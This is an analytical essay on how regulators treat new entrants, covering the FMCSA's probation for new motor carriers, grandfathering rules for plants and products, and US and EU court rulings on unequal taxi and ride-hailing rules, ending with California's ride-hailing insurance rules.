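Since January 2003, companies that start sending trucks or buses across US state lines have spent their first 18 months on probation. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) runs the scheme, but state officials do most of the work, which centres on one audit of each company's safety management. Under a 2008 rule, a company can fail automatically for breaking any of 16 regulations, for example by running trucks without a drug and alcohol testing programme. In 2012 Congress shortened the deadline for the audit to 12 months for freight companies and 120 days for coach companies, which immediately made more than 18,000 audits overdue.

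The scheme costs the government little. According to FMCSA's *The New Entrant Safety Review Report to Congress* (2017), about 34,000 companies entered each year from 2011 to 2015, and the pass rate rose from 68 to 82 percent. The audits cost $32 million in 2016, or roughly $1,100 each at the previous year's volume. Fatal crashes involving new carriers killed 494 people in 2022 and cost over $5.5 billion by Stowe's figures, or about $11 million per death. Preventing one death per 10,000 audits would therefore cover the government's spending, though not the carriers' time.

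Since the 1980s, researchers have studied whether new carriers crash more. In 1988, Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara described a "safety learning curve" among carriers with federal licences to haul other people's goods. *Background to New Entrant Safety Fitness Assurance Process* (2000), by the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, sets out their results and those of a follow-up on data from 1991 to 1995. In the table below, the 2015 figures come from FMCSA, and the last row is from an analysis that Stowe presented.

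| Carriers | Measure | New | Established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed hauliers, 1986–88 | crashes per million miles | 0.81 (up to about 3 years old) | 0.55 (over about 6 years) |
| All types, 1991–95 | preventable crashes per million miles | 0.51 (first year) | 0.41 (over 10 years) |
| All types, 2015 | crashes per 100 vehicles | 3.31 | 2.10 |
| Carriers that completed probation in 2015–20 | crashes per 100 vehicles in the next 24 months | 8.64 | 4.26 |

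New carriers did worse in every row of the table, but among companies that carried their own goods in 1991–95, those in their first year had fewer crashes per mile than those with one to ten years' experience. The Volpe Center also found two errors in the follow-up. The analysts had counted only preventable crashes, unlike Corsi and Fanara, and the official definition of a crash had changed partway through the period.

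The Volpe Center's *New Entrant Safety Research* (1998), a repeat with better crash data, found no learning curve for crashes. The most experienced carriers usually had the lowest crash rate, but the rates in between rose and fell with no steady pattern. Violations of safety rules did fall steadily with age. It called the crash results inconclusive, partly because many companies had registered long after they began operating, so some of the "new" carriers were old ones. Truckinginfo's *Study Shows Safety Learning Curve for New Carriers* reports that a later FMCSA study put nearly half of new carriers in the worst quarter for crashes, against less than a quarter of experienced ones.

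New carriers are also small, which makes it hard to separate the effects of inexperience from those of size. FMCSA has put the share with fewer than 15 vehicles at 99 percent. The 2015–20 comparison deals with this best because it compared new carriers with established ones of similar size. It found twice as many crashes per vehicle among the newer carriers, though they may drive each truck further.

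In 2015 a minority of new carriers seems to have caused much of new carriers' excess crashes. Inspectors put a truck or driver "out of service" when a fault is too serious for the trip to continue. Some new carriers were flagged because at least half of their inspections over 90 days led to an out-of-service order. These carriers had 7.12 crashes per 100 vehicles, more than three times the rate for established carriers. FMCSA concluded that they largely explained why new carriers did worse. They could fully explain the difference only if they owned about 24 percent of all new carriers' vehicles, and the agency did not publish their share.

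The evidence that probation itself improves safety is weak. Among carriers that entered in 2014, the share of inspections that put a vehicle or driver out of service fell from 30 percent in the first month to 23 percent in the eighteenth, compared with 16 percent for established carriers. The fall could be due to learning, the audit or the worst companies leaving. FMCSA acknowledged that crash rates among newcomers as a group had not improved. The carriers in the last row of the table had completed the programme and still crashed twice as often as their peers.

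FMCSA therefore asked Congress to drop the audit of every newcomer and let it use inspection results to choose which carriers to audit. This fits the updating example, in which warning signs should count for more than time elapsed. The trade associations for established truckers want more audits. In a letter to Congress, they complained that the audits reached less than a quarter of the carriers in the programme and that only 58.5 percent of the audits were on time, according to Land Line's *Trucking groups want Congress, FMCSA to crack down on bad actors* (2026). Their members compete with the newcomers, so they have a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to want stricter entry rules.

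Training new carriers in the rules may prevent more crashes than auditing them. In 2005–06, 221 new carriers in Montana received half a day of individual training, and they later had 0.06 to 0.065 crashes per driver, against 0.112 in a control group. In a second project in 2010–12, trained carriers had 0.067 crashes per driver against 0.085. Stowe's slides give this as a reduction of nearly 30 percent, but that comes from dividing the difference by the lower rate, and the correct figure is 21 percent. The analysis also left out 39 carriers that had skipped an optional practice audit, and 34 others. Carriers that finish optional exercises are probably already more careful, so the training itself may have done less than these figures suggest.

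Congress told FMCSA in 2012 to set a written exam for new carriers, but there is still no exam. FreightWaves' *The Safety Audit Comes After the Trucks Are Already Rolling* reports that the agency first asked for comments on the idea in 2009 and now aims to publish its next proposal in November 2026. Opponents argue that an exam would not show whether a company can run a working safety system, and that it would burden owner-drivers while dishonest operators got around it.

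### New banks and new airlines

Problems at a new bank take longer to appear than problems at a new haulier. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a US bank fails, used to treat a bank as new for three years. During that time it examined the bank more often, required extra capital and expected to approve major changes to the business plan in advance. In 2009 it extended the period to seven years for the banks it supervises directly, because young banks made up a disproportionate share of recent failures and most of the young banks that failed did so between their fourth and seventh years. It returned to a three-year period in 2016.

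By the FDIC's count, about 13 percent of the banks that opened between 2000 and 2008 later failed, compared with about 5 percent of small established banks. A new bank starts with plenty of capital and few loans, and it takes years for loans to go bad. The updating example assumed a steady accident rate. When risk builds up over time, as it does here, a few years without problems at the start are poor evidence of safety. A seven-year period of stricter rules for new banks fit the pattern of failures better than a three-year one.

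There is little evidence on whether the longer period prevented failures, because hardly any banks opened while it applied. Critics blamed the regulation for the lack of new banks, but Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that at least three quarters of the fall would have happened anyway, because of low interest rates and a weak economy.

New US airlines face their main hurdle before their first flight. They need a safety certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration, and they must show the Department of Transportation that they have enough money to operate for three months without revenue. This financial requirement partly addresses the judgment-proof problem. Many new airlines started after Congress ended federal control of routes and fares in 1978. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler of the University of California, Berkeley, compared them with the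 older airlines and found no evidence that they were less safe.

In 1996, by contrast, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that new airlines had higher average rates of accidents, safety incidents and enforcement actions in their early years. The two findings cover different generations of airlines, and enforcement actions partly reflect how closely inspectors look. Accidents are so rare that one crash can change the comparison. ValuJet, which had started flying in 1993, lost an aircraft with 110 people on board in May 1996, and the aviation agency then tightened its supervision of new airlines.

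### New plants, old plants and past compliers

A power company can fit pollution equipment more cheaply while building a plant than once it is running. This is a reason to be stricter with new plants and products, whoever owns them, so an incumbent that opens a new plant should meet the stricter standard too.

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, defended sparing firms that obeyed an earlier rule from having to meet a new one. He imagined a firm that installed an approved smoke scrubber five years ago, before a better and cheaper one came on the market. Suppose the new scrubber costs $10 million and prevents $25 million of harm, while the old one prevents $18 million. A firm building a factory should install the new one, for a net gain of $15 million. The existing factory would pay $10 million plus, say, $3 million to remove the old scrubber, and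 prevent only $7 million of additional harm, so forcing it to change would waste $6 million.

Shavell's argument applies only to precautions that last, which can include staff training and reporting systems as well as equipment. Last year's weekly checks of a tank for leaks do not make this year's any cheaper, so old and new firms should meet the same revised standard for such checks. Shavell also assumes that a regulator sets the standard. If the firm had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would compare the same costs and benefits itself, and nobody would need to exempt it. Where officials can't treat old and new firms differently, Shavell would leave a rule unchanged until the gain from new firms exceeds the waste at existing ones. The EU has taken a milder course, giving AI models already on the market extra time to comply.

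Shavell compared the costs of equipment already in place, but economists who study grandfathering also ask how long owners will keep that equipment. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) uses a model of machines that cost more to maintain as they age. Suppose a machine earns $100,000 a year and its maintenance cost grows by $10,000 a year. Its owner scraps it after ten years, when maintenance uses up the earnings. A strict rule for new machines makes them more expensive, so firms buy fewer, output falls and prices rise. If the higher prices raise each machine's earnings to $120,000, owners keep the old ones for twelve years. When new machines are cleaner even without the rule, this delay can increase total pollution for a time.

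American car standards seem to have had this effect briefly. Howard Gruenspecht estimated in 1982 that the stricter emissions limits on new cars from 1981 would cut sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years, as drivers held on to older cars. He calculated that, compared with keeping the old limits, carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1 percent higher for four years and hydrocarbons up to 2 percent higher, while nitrogen oxides would be lower throughout. After six years all three would be lower, and by 1990 hydrocarbons would be 15 percent lower. These numbers came from a model of how buyers respond to prices, so they are weaker evidence than measured emissions. They suggest that the standards were worthwhile but took longer to work than intended.

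Power stations last much longer than cars, so delays in replacing them matter more. Under the Clean Air Act, new or substantially modified plants had to install the best available controls, while existing plants did not. One study that Stavins reviewed found that environmental regulation raised the average age of power plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983. It mostly found no significant effect of plant age on emissions, perhaps because new coal plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s. But another study concluded that the delay harmed the environment. Later research found that utilities used new plants less because their scrubbers were expensive to run, and relied more on old plants without scrubbers.

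The rule on modifications also gave owners a reason to put off improvements, because an owner who made an old plant more efficient risked losing its exemption. Shavell defends grandfathering, but he too criticised the treatment of these plants, because the exemption lasted so long and let owners rebuild dirty plants extensively without losing it. He and Stavins therefore disagree less than they seem to. An exemption that ends when the old equipment would normally wear out saves the cost of early replacement without encouraging the owner to keep the equipment running longer.

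Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, described the same bias across American safety law. Regulators usually set standards for old hazards, so a firm can carry on until an agency proves there is a significant risk. They screen new products, so the maker must prove safety before selling anything. Screening shifts the costs of research and delay to the maker. Huber gave the example of a perfectly safe pesticide that would need $20 million of tests but earn only $19 million, so nobody submits it for approval.

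His main objection was that new products usually replace older ones, and agencies often could not legally compare the two. American regulators banned plastic bottles that leached traces of a carcinogen, but could not consider that exploding glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of people a year. He proposed that one agency should regulate all products that serve the same purpose and compare their risks.

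Suppose an old sweetener kills ten people a year per million users and a new one would kill four. If the regulator rejects the new one because it allows no more than one death per million, six more people die each year for every million who would have switched. But the new sweetener might also attract people who used neither. If a million people used the old one and three million would use the new one, deaths would rise from ten to twelve. Huber wrote that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace", and supported this with examples but no count. Trucking is a counterexample if the claim is applied to companies rather than products, because a load probably travels with more risk when it moves from an established carrier to a new one. Stricter entry rules are more likely to improve safety there than in the car market, where the new product was cleaner.

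### Rules for industries that are still young

Wansley, in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argued that regulators tend to miss the best time to act. To make a rule, a US agency must answer public comments, estimate costs and benefits, and defend the result in court. With a new technology it lacks the facts to do this, so it waits. Meanwhile the start-ups grow, hire lobbyists and form a trade association, and customers become attached to the product. By the time the agency has its evidence, the industry can block the rule. Wansley's example was mobile phones, which had about five million American subscribers in 1990. If scientists had shown then that the phones caused cancer (there is no evidence that they do), restricting them would have been far easier than it would be today.

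He proposed that agencies should be able to suspend a risky new technology temporarily while they run experiments on it, and should then have to write a rule or lift the ban. Delay by regulators can also hurt a good technology. He thought one highly publicised collision might turn the public against self-driving cars before regulators had prepared for them. He accepted that experiments might be impossible or unethical for catastrophic risks, and of little use for harms that take decades to appear. He wrote that he could not prove his claims in the abstract, and he relied on case studies of fracking and e-cigarettes. He called his evidence on self-driving cars only suggestive.

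Stavins and Huber both explained bad rules by the weak political opposition to regulating newcomers. According to Stavins, established firms welcome strict standards for new plants because these keep competitors out, and legislators like to put the cost on factories that do not exist yet and so employ no voters. Huber added that consumers do not protest about products they have never had. Rules for newcomers are therefore easy to pass whether or not they are justified, and an agency that acts early on little evidence has less protection against incumbents in neighbouring markets who want a rival suspended. Wansley's expiry date limits the damage from such a mistake.

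Wansley's argument also doesn't support treating the newest firm in an industry more harshly than the others. In a young industry nearly every firm is new, and the first to grow large would have the lobbying power he feared.

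## How courts judge unequal rules: taxis and ride-hailing

A firm can sue over how a government divides duties between newcomers and incumbents. American taxi owners did so in several cities because new ride-hailing companies such as Uber had lighter rules. In Barcelona, private-hire firms sued because their rules were heavier than those for taxis. American courts look for any reasonable ground for the distinction, while EU courts expect the government to justify it, so a rule that American courts uphold can be struck down in the EU. The judges in these cases did not calculate break-even sizes or accident rates.

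### Chicago's two rulebooks

A ride-hailing company uses a phone app to match passengers with drivers, who mostly drive their own cars. Chicago had no rules for these companies until May 2014, when it passed an ordinance much more permissive than the one for taxis. Taxi and limousine owners sued, along with firms that lent them money or insured them. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *Illinois Transportation Trade Association v. City of Chicago* (2015), set out the differences that they complained of:

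| Subject | Taxis | Ride-hailing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on drivers | by the Chicago police | by the company |
| Drug tests | every year | a drug policy, but no compulsory tests |
| Vehicle inspections | regular, by the city | none by the city, and no fixed interval |
| Liability insurance | at least $350,000 per accident | $1 million during a ride, $20,000 while the driver waits for one |
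| Yearly licence fee | $1,200 per taxi | $10,000 per company |
| Fares | the city sets a maximum | the company decides |
| Wheelchair access | 5 percent of cars in groups of more than 20 taxis | no requirement |

The ride-hailing rules were lighter in most respects, but they required more insurance during a ride. That policy could be one that paid only after other cover ran out. Fees were much lower for ride-hailing. Chicago had issued 6,800 taxi licences, which at $1,200 each would bring in about $8.2 million a year, while a ride-hailing company paid $10,000 however many cars it had.

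Owners had also paid for their licences, known as medallions, which they said sold for $325,000 to $375,000 each. They said lenders had more than $900 million in outstanding loans on medallions.

The owners made seven claims. Five were in effect complaints that the city had destroyed the medallions' value, either by taking property without compensation or by breaking a promise. Coleman dismissed these five because no law guaranteed a medallion's value and the city could have lowered the price at any time by issuing more medallions. The other two rested on the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids a state or city to deny anyone the equal protection of its laws. The owners said Chicago had broken it before 2014, by not enforcing the taxi rules against ride-hailing companies, and again by passing the lighter ordinance.

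Coleman let the equal protection claims go ahead. The city had argued that taxis and ride-hailing cars were too different to compare, but she rejected each of its reasons. She saw no material difference between hailing a taxi on the street and requesting a car in an app. She reasoned that taxi passengers can also book in advance, that they enter a contract when they get in, and that taxis must display the driver's name and photograph. The city had created the difference in fares by regulating one service and not the other, so in her view it could not rely on that difference.

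She also accepted that Chicago had a legitimate interest in more, cheaper and more varied transport, but could not see what this had to do with drug tests or inspections. She wrote that the distinctions appeared "utterly arbitrary". This is the weakest part of her opinion. Someone with a spare car and a free evening is more likely to start driving if they don't have to attend a course or book a city inspection. Lighter rules therefore plausibly increase the supply of rides, though whether the extra rides are worth the extra risk is a separate question.

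A spokeswoman for the owners' trade association told the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin that the case was about public safety. However, Coleman had not found that ride-hailing was less safe or that the ordinance was unconstitutional. The city had asked her to dismiss the case before anyone produced evidence, and at that stage a judge must accept the facts alleged in the complaint as true. In April 2016 the district court again refused to dismiss the equal protection claims, but it also refused the owners' request for an early order against the ordinance.

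### Posner's answer

The appeal went to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. In *Illinois Transportation Trade v. City of Chicago* (2016), the court rejected all seven claims. Richard Posner, a judge known for applying economics to law, wrote the opinion.

He agreed with Coleman about the medallions. A medallion gives its owner the right to run a taxi but not to be free of competition, just as a coffee shop's licence does not let its owner stop a tea shop from opening. He wrote that if old businesses could block new ones, we might still have the horse and buggy instead of taxis.

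He thought that Coleman had taken the words "equal protection" too literally. If every entrant had to obey every rule that binds incumbents, necessary or not, regulation would wipe out any cost advantage the entrant had, and customers would be worse off. He thought courts should instead ask whether the differences between the two sets of rules were "arbitrary or defensible". He gave the example of pet licensing. Most American towns require licenses for dogs but not for cats, and dog owners don't claim a constitutional right to have cats licensed too. The difference is defensible because dogs are on average bigger, louder and more likely to bite.

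Posner found four relevant differences between taxis and ride-hailing:

- Only taxis may pick up people who hail them in the street. Such passengers seldom know anything about the driver, so it makes sense for the city to screen drivers and fix fares.
- A ride-hailing customer signs up first, and the resulting contract covers fares, driver qualifications and insurance. The company takes primary responsibility for screening drivers.
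- The customer learns the driver's name before the ride and sees pictures of the driver and the car.
- Many ride-hailing drivers work part-time, and so probably put fewer miles on their cars than taxi drivers do, with less wear and less risk of a breakdown or accident.

The ban on street hails was a matter of law, and anyone with a phone could check what the app displayed, but the safety conclusions were assumptions. Posner cited nothing to show that company screening caught as many dangerous drivers as a police check, or that a passenger who has seen a photograph is any safer. He introduced the point about mileage with "it is believed" and gave no source. Part of his description of Uber came from a HowStuffWorks article.

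Even if the mileage claim is true, it supports a narrower rule than Chicago's. Suppose brakes need a check every 30,000 miles. A taxi that covers 60,000 miles a year then needs two inspections a year, while a part-time ride-hailing car that covers 15,000 needs one every two years. But a full-time ride-hailing car that covers 60,000 miles needs as many as the taxi. A mileage threshold for both kinds of car would make more sense than Chicago's rule, which depends on the type of service.

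Posner also reasoned that ride-hailing could never have established itself if all customers had thought it identical to taxis. That doesn't follow, because customers might have thought the rides much the same and taken the cheaper one. Ride-hailing was cheaper to provide partly because the city imposed fewer requirements on it.

### Rational-basis review

Posner's guesses were enough to win the case because of the standard American courts apply. Almost every law treats some people differently from others, so judges examine a distinction closely only if it is of a suspect kind, such as race, or affects a fundamental right. For ordinary business regulation they use rational-basis review, under which a distinction stands if it is reasonably connected to a legitimate aim. The government doesn't need evidence of the connection, and the reason that saves the law need not be the one legislators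 had in mind. The challenger has to rule out every reason a judge could reasonably imagine. So it was enough that Chicago could have believed part-timers drive less.

The owners never got to present evidence on inspections or crashes, because the Seventh Circuit ordered the district court to dismiss their claims permanently.

On the same day, Posner decided a companion case in the Seventh Circuit, *Joe Sanfelippo Cabs, Inc. v. City of Milwaukee* (2016). Milwaukee had stopped issuing taxi permits in 1992, though owners could still renew or sell the ones they had. By 2013 the number of permits had fallen from about 370 to about 320, one taxi for every 1,850 residents, and a permit could cost $150,000. This was an extreme form of grandfathering, because a newcomer could enter the market only by buying an existing permit. A state court struck down the cap under Wisconsin's constitution. The city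 then held a lottery for 100 new permits, which drew 1,700 applicants, and in 2014 it removed the cap.

The existing owners argued that Milwaukee had taken their property, a claim that Posner said "borders on the absurd". The freeze had no fixed term, so the owners knew that the city could end it. Posner said the case might have been different if the city had agreed by contract to freeze permits for 50 years, perhaps to encourage owners to buy better cars and hire better drivers. Much of the competition in Milwaukee came from new taxi firms under the same rules, so the decision is less relevant to unequal duties than the Chicago one.

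Later federal appeals courts have agreed with Posner about ride-hailing. The Second Circuit's *Progressive Credit Union v. City of New York* (2018) held that New York's medallion taxis and its for-hire vehicles were not similarly situated, which alone defeats most claims of unequal treatment. Taxi owners in Miami and Newark also lost in 2018. The Newark judges went further than Posner in admitting that the distinction was weak. They accepted that the result might look unfair to people who had invested under the old rules, and that a ban on street hails hardly burdens a ride-hailing company, because it never wanted to pick up passengers that way. But they thought that the few minutes between booking a car and getting into it gave customers time to check the driver's details and cancel, and that this justified stricter rules for taxis.

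In 2018, a San Francisco cab company lost in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Bayles (2018), in *9th Circ. Won't Revive Suit Over Calif. Ride-Hailing Reg*, reported that the company lost because it had no standing, meaning that it was not entitled to bring that challenge. The judges did not decide whether the rules were reasonable, though the Ninth Circuit is sometimes counted on the same side.

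Cities that help established firms usually win too. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit upheld Portland rules that favoured taxis over sedans for hire, in *Speed's Auto Services Group, Inc. v. City of Portland*, an unpublished ruling that does not bind later courts. The court said that rules meant only to protect one part of an industry at another's expense would be unlawful, but it accepted the city's interest in a healthy transport market as legitimate. It also cited a 2011 ruling in which the Fifth Circuit upheld Houston rules that allegedly favoured "full-service" taxi companies.

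In 2018 San Francisco gave priority for lucrative airport pick-ups to taxi drivers who had recently bought medallions from the city for $250,000, just before Uber and Lyft took much of the business. Drivers who had held medallions for many years sued, and the Ninth Circuit rejected their constitutional claims. A rule that distinguishes by date of entry can therefore pass rational-basis review even within a single trade, though San Francisco's rule allocated customers and did not relax safety checks.

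Platforms have had no more lasting success than taxi owners. In 2023, three Ninth Circuit judges let Uber pursue a claim that California had written an employment law out of hostility to companies like Uber, according to the law firm Taft's *Ninth Circuit's Recalibration of Equal Protection Favors Businesses*. But an eleven-judge panel of the same court ruled against Uber in *Olson v. State of California* (2024).

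### Barcelona and the proportionality test

In Spain, companies such as Uber and Cabify work with private-hire vehicles, cars with a driver that customers must book in advance. Until 2009, national law limited these vehicles to one for every thirty taxis. After Spain abolished the limit, the number of private-hire firms in Barcelona rose sharply until 2015. In 2018 the metropolitan authority restored the ratio for the Barcelona area and required a local licence on top of the national one. With 10,523 taxi licences, the ratio allowed about 350 private-hire vehicles. Fifteen firms challenged the rules in court, and the Catalan judges asked the EU's highest court for guidance.

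The European Court of Justice explained its test in *Prestige and Limousine* (2023). The EU treaty guarantees freedom of establishment, the right to set up a business in another member state. Any rule that makes this harder or less attractive counts as a restriction, even if it treats local and foreign firms alike. Under the proportionality test, a government can keep the restriction only if it serves an overriding public interest, is suited to achieving that aim in a consistent and systematic way, and goes no further than the aim requires.

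Barcelona offered three aims: to keep taxis good, safe and accessible by preserving a balance between them and private-hire cars, to manage traffic and public space, and to protect the environment. The court accepted the last two. It did not accept the economic viability of taxis as a justification, because a purely economic aim cannot justify restricting a treaty freedom. It had ruled in 2010 that a government can't shut out a bus operator to keep a competing route profitable.

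Safety is a legitimate aim, and the court agreed that rules for taxis serve it. But a cap on private-hire cars does not make any taxi safer. Barcelona therefore had to argue that the cap protects taxi drivers' income and that this income pays for good service, and the court did not accept that argument.

The refusal looks a little too quick. Suppose a taxi makes twelve trips a day at a profit of €5 each, and the law also requires it to serve eight passengers a day at a loss of €5 each, perhaps in distant suburbs. It earns €20 a day. If private-hire cars take half of the profitable trips, it loses €10 a day, and the owner gives up. The suburban passengers then have no taxi, so the harm goes beyond the taxi firms' finances.

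A separate provision of EU law lets a state entrust a firm with a "service of general economic interest" and shield it from competition as far as the task requires. The court found nothing to show that Barcelona's taxis had such a task. Spanish law called taxis a service of general interest and regulated them heavily, but that was not enough. An official act would have to define the duties precisely, and competition would have to obstruct taxis in carrying them out.

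The judges then considered the local licence and the cap separately. They were fairly receptive to the licence because private-hire vehicles look like any other car, so in a large city, checks that start only once the cars are on the road may come too late. But the criteria must be objective, be public in advance and leave no room for arbitrary decisions, and the city must not repeat checks that the national licence already includes. The Catalan court had to decide whether Barcelona met these conditions.

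The cap failed for lack of evidence. Private-hire firms and the European Commission argued that the vehicles reduce the use of private cars and were unlikely to block street parking, since the city required their owners to provide parking elsewhere. Neither Barcelona nor the Spanish government refuted this. At the hearing, the government said it knew of no study of how private-hire cars affected Barcelona's traffic, or of what the regulation would achieve. The court added that milder measures might be enough, such as limits at certain hours or in certain districts, or emission standards. It left the final assessment to the Catalan court, which later annulled the regulation.

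The private-hire firms also argued that the rules were illegal state aid for taxis, but the judges rejected this. They relied on *Eventech*, their 2015 decision about London's policy of letting black cabs, but not minicabs, drive in bus lanes. State aid requires the government to give up money or take on a financial risk, and Barcelona had done neither. A rule that shifts customers from one group of firms to another is therefore not state aid merely because it greatly benefits the winners.

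### Catalonia and Germany since the ruling

Catalan politicians have since tried to protect taxis openly, through legislation, after the Barcelona authority failed to do so with a cap. In September 2025 five parties with a combined majority in the Catalan parliament introduced a bill that would make taxis a service of general economic interest, as El Periódico's *La ley del taxi llega al Parlament* (2026) reported. Taxis would have official fares and duties of universal, accessible and continuous service, according to Europa Press' *El Parlament sigue la tramitación de la ley del taxi*. Setting out these duties answers the court's complaint that nobody had defined the taxis' task.

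The bill would restrict taxis' competitors more harshly than the old restriction did. It would gradually eliminate private-hire licences for urban trips. The cars could continue only as a special category that customers must book at least two hours ahead and for at least an hour, according to El Periódico's *La ley del Taxi empieza el trámite parlamentario* (2026), so anyone who wanted a car immediately would have to take a taxi.

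EU judges could still ask whether taxis would be unable to perform their duties without this protection. Àngels Esteller of the conservative People's Party complained that the parties had not introduced the text as a government bill, which would have come with supporting reports. Her party has its own reasons to oppose the bill, but the cap failed because too few studies supported it. In March 2026 taxi groups suggested letting private-hire operators exchange their licences for seven-year taxi licences, partly to keep the dispute out of court.

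Parliament voted on 11 March 2026 to proceed with the bill, though some of the bill's sponsors already wanted to amend it. It was still a proposal in November, when private-hire firms protested that parliament was rushing the hearings, according to *VTC Firms Denounce Fast-Tracked Taxi Law* (Barna News, 2026). In early December, the taxi drivers' association Élite Taxi was discussing vehicle checks and Catalan language requirements with Barcelona's mayor, according to *Taxi group and Barcelona mayor discuss transport law* (Barna News, 2026).

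Germany does not cap the number of private-hire cars but restricts how they work. They must return to base after a ride unless another booking has come in, whereas taxis can wait at a rank. Since 2021 federal law has also allowed local authorities to set minimum fares for private-hire cars, with the stated purpose of protecting public transport interests. In 2025 Heidelberg became the first city to do so. After the Barcelona ruling, a city would be unwise to defend a minimum fare as a way to keep taxis in business. Figures on traffic or on how many people have no other transport would be a better defence.

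### One inspection rule under both tests

Suppose a city requires an extra vehicle inspection each year for ride-hailing cars but not for taxis. Inspecting the 10,000 ride-hailing cars costs €100 each, including the driver's time, or €1 million a year. Without the inspections, defects in these cars would cause 20 crashes a year, with average damage of €60,000. The inspections prevent half of these crashes, which saves €600,000. The rule therefore costs €400,000 a year more than it saves.

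An American court would uphold the rule. The city's lawyer could argue that ride-hailing drivers use private cars and that a private owner may neglect the brakes, without having to prove it. The company could present crash figures showing that the rule costs more than it saves, but the inspections do prevent ten crashes, so the rule has a rational connection to safety. The city would also win if it required the extra inspection for taxis instead, because taxis probably drive more miles.

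A victory under rational-basis review therefore shows that a government may adopt a rule, not that the rule is wise. The US Supreme Court has said that the test does not let judges assess a law's wisdom or fairness. Posner, who clearly liked competition, described Chicago's policy as "a legally permissible choice". Under the reasoning of the Portland ruling, Chicago could probably also have lawfully applied most of the taxi rules to Uber. A legislator who wants to give newcomers lighter safety duties can cite the Chicago case to show that courts will allow it, but needs other evidence that passengers will be as safe.

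In an EU court the city would have to prove more. Road safety is an acceptable aim, but the city would have to show that the inspection suits that aim, using data on how often ride-hailing cars have dangerous defects and how many of those defects an inspection finds. It would also have to explain why taxis are exempt. A good answer would be that taxis already pass the same inspection. But if taxis have just as many defects and nobody inspects them, the city is not pursuing safety consistently. And if the national roadworthiness test covers the same brakes and tyres at about the same time, the city can't call the extra inspection necessary.

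The hardest part would be to show that no milder rule would be enough. Suppose that 3,000 of the cars are more than eight years old and account for 16 of the 20 crashes. Inspecting only those cars would cost €300,000 a year and prevent eight crashes, saving €480,000. This narrower rule would gain €180,000 a year, whereas the wider one would lose €400,000. The company would therefore argue that the city should inspect only the older cars.

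The city could reply that the milder rule would prevent eight crashes rather than ten. Judges can strike down a rule in favour of a milder one only if the milder one achieves the aim, and EU governments have some freedom to decide how much safety they want. If the judges accepted preventing ten crashes as the aim, the wider rule might survive, even though inspecting the 7,000 newer cars costs €700,000 and prevents two crashes worth €120,000.

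## Ride-hailing: separate safety rules and their results

American courts let governments write separate safety rules for newcomers, so whether such rules are good depends on their results. California wrote the first statewide set for ride-hailing in 2013, which had 28 rules according to ABC7 News' *CA becomes first state to regulate ridesharing services*.

### California's new category

State law then recognised three kinds of paid passenger transport. Cities and counties regulated taxis. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulated charter-party carriers, such as limousines that customers book in advance, and passenger-stage companies, such as airport shuttles. In 2012 the commission's staff sent Uber, Lyft and their smaller rival SideCar orders to stop and $20,000 citations for operating without authority. The staff then signed settlements that let the companies keep operating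 while the commission wrote rules.

Uber argued that it was a software company, and that its app no more made it a transport business than an app showing people their power use made Google an electricity company. The commission answered that Google's app handled no payments, while Uber collected the fare and kept a share. Lyft and SideCar argued that their passengers only made donations, and the commission answered that any business benefit counts as payment. San Francisco's transport agency and airport saw no reason to hold the newcomers to lower standards than other carriers. Lyft replied that the existing rules would create unreasonable barriers to entry.

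The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) created the "transportation network company" (TNC), which uses an app to connect passengers with drivers who use their own cars. A TNC may not own a fleet, and its drivers may not accept street hails. The definition depends on the type of service, although the commission described the industry as "nascent" and the decision's full title mentions "new entrants". An established taxi company could apply for the same permit, and Uber would not lose its permit by growing old or large.

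*Memo to Supervisor Mar* (2014), by budget analysts for the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, compares the two regimes. The table combines its findings with the commission's 2013 rules.

| Duty | San Francisco taxis | Ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | fingerprints, whole adult history | company check by Social Security number, seven years |
| Training | four-day school and one day with the city, an exam after each | company programme, no set content or exam |
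| Liability insurance | $1 million | $1 million while "providing TNC services" |
| Insurance for injured drivers | compulsory | not compulsory |
| Inspections | by the city or its agent, every 12 months, or every 6 above 200,000 miles | 19 points, every year, by the company or a licensed garage |
| Fares | the city decides | the company decides |
| Number of vehicles | 1,976 | no limit, an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 drivers |

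The city had 20 staff posts to enforce the taxi rules, while the state had 29 to cover all the ride-hailing companies, limousine firms and other charter carriers in California.

Fares and vehicle numbers have little to do with safety, and lower prices may not explain the newcomers' success. At the analysts' average rates, a three-mile, twelve-minute trip cost $14.64 by ride-hailing and $11.20 in a taxi that met no delays, though the averages may include more expensive services. The cap on taxis probably mattered more, because the city could not quickly add taxis on a busy night.

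A fatal crash soon exposed a gap in the insurance rule. On New Year's Eve 2013, an UberX driver waiting for a request hit a family in San Francisco and killed a six-year-old girl. Uber said he was not providing services at the time. According to Insurance Journal's *New Insurance Rules for California Ridesharing in Effect Today* (2015), the legislature responded with a law that divides a driver's work into three periods. While a driver waits with the app open, the policy must cover $50,000 for one injured person, $100,000 for several and $30,000 for property, plus $200,000 in excess coverage. In the other two periods, from accepting a ride until the last passenger gets out, it must cover $1 million.

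If a driver injures a pedestrian and the damages come to $600,000, a taxi's policy pays the full amount, and so does a ride-hailing policy during a trip. If the ride-hailing driver was waiting for a request, the compulsory insurance pays only $250,000, and the pedestrian has to pursue the driver or the company for the rest. The company may be able to pay, but the pedestrian would first have to prove it liable.

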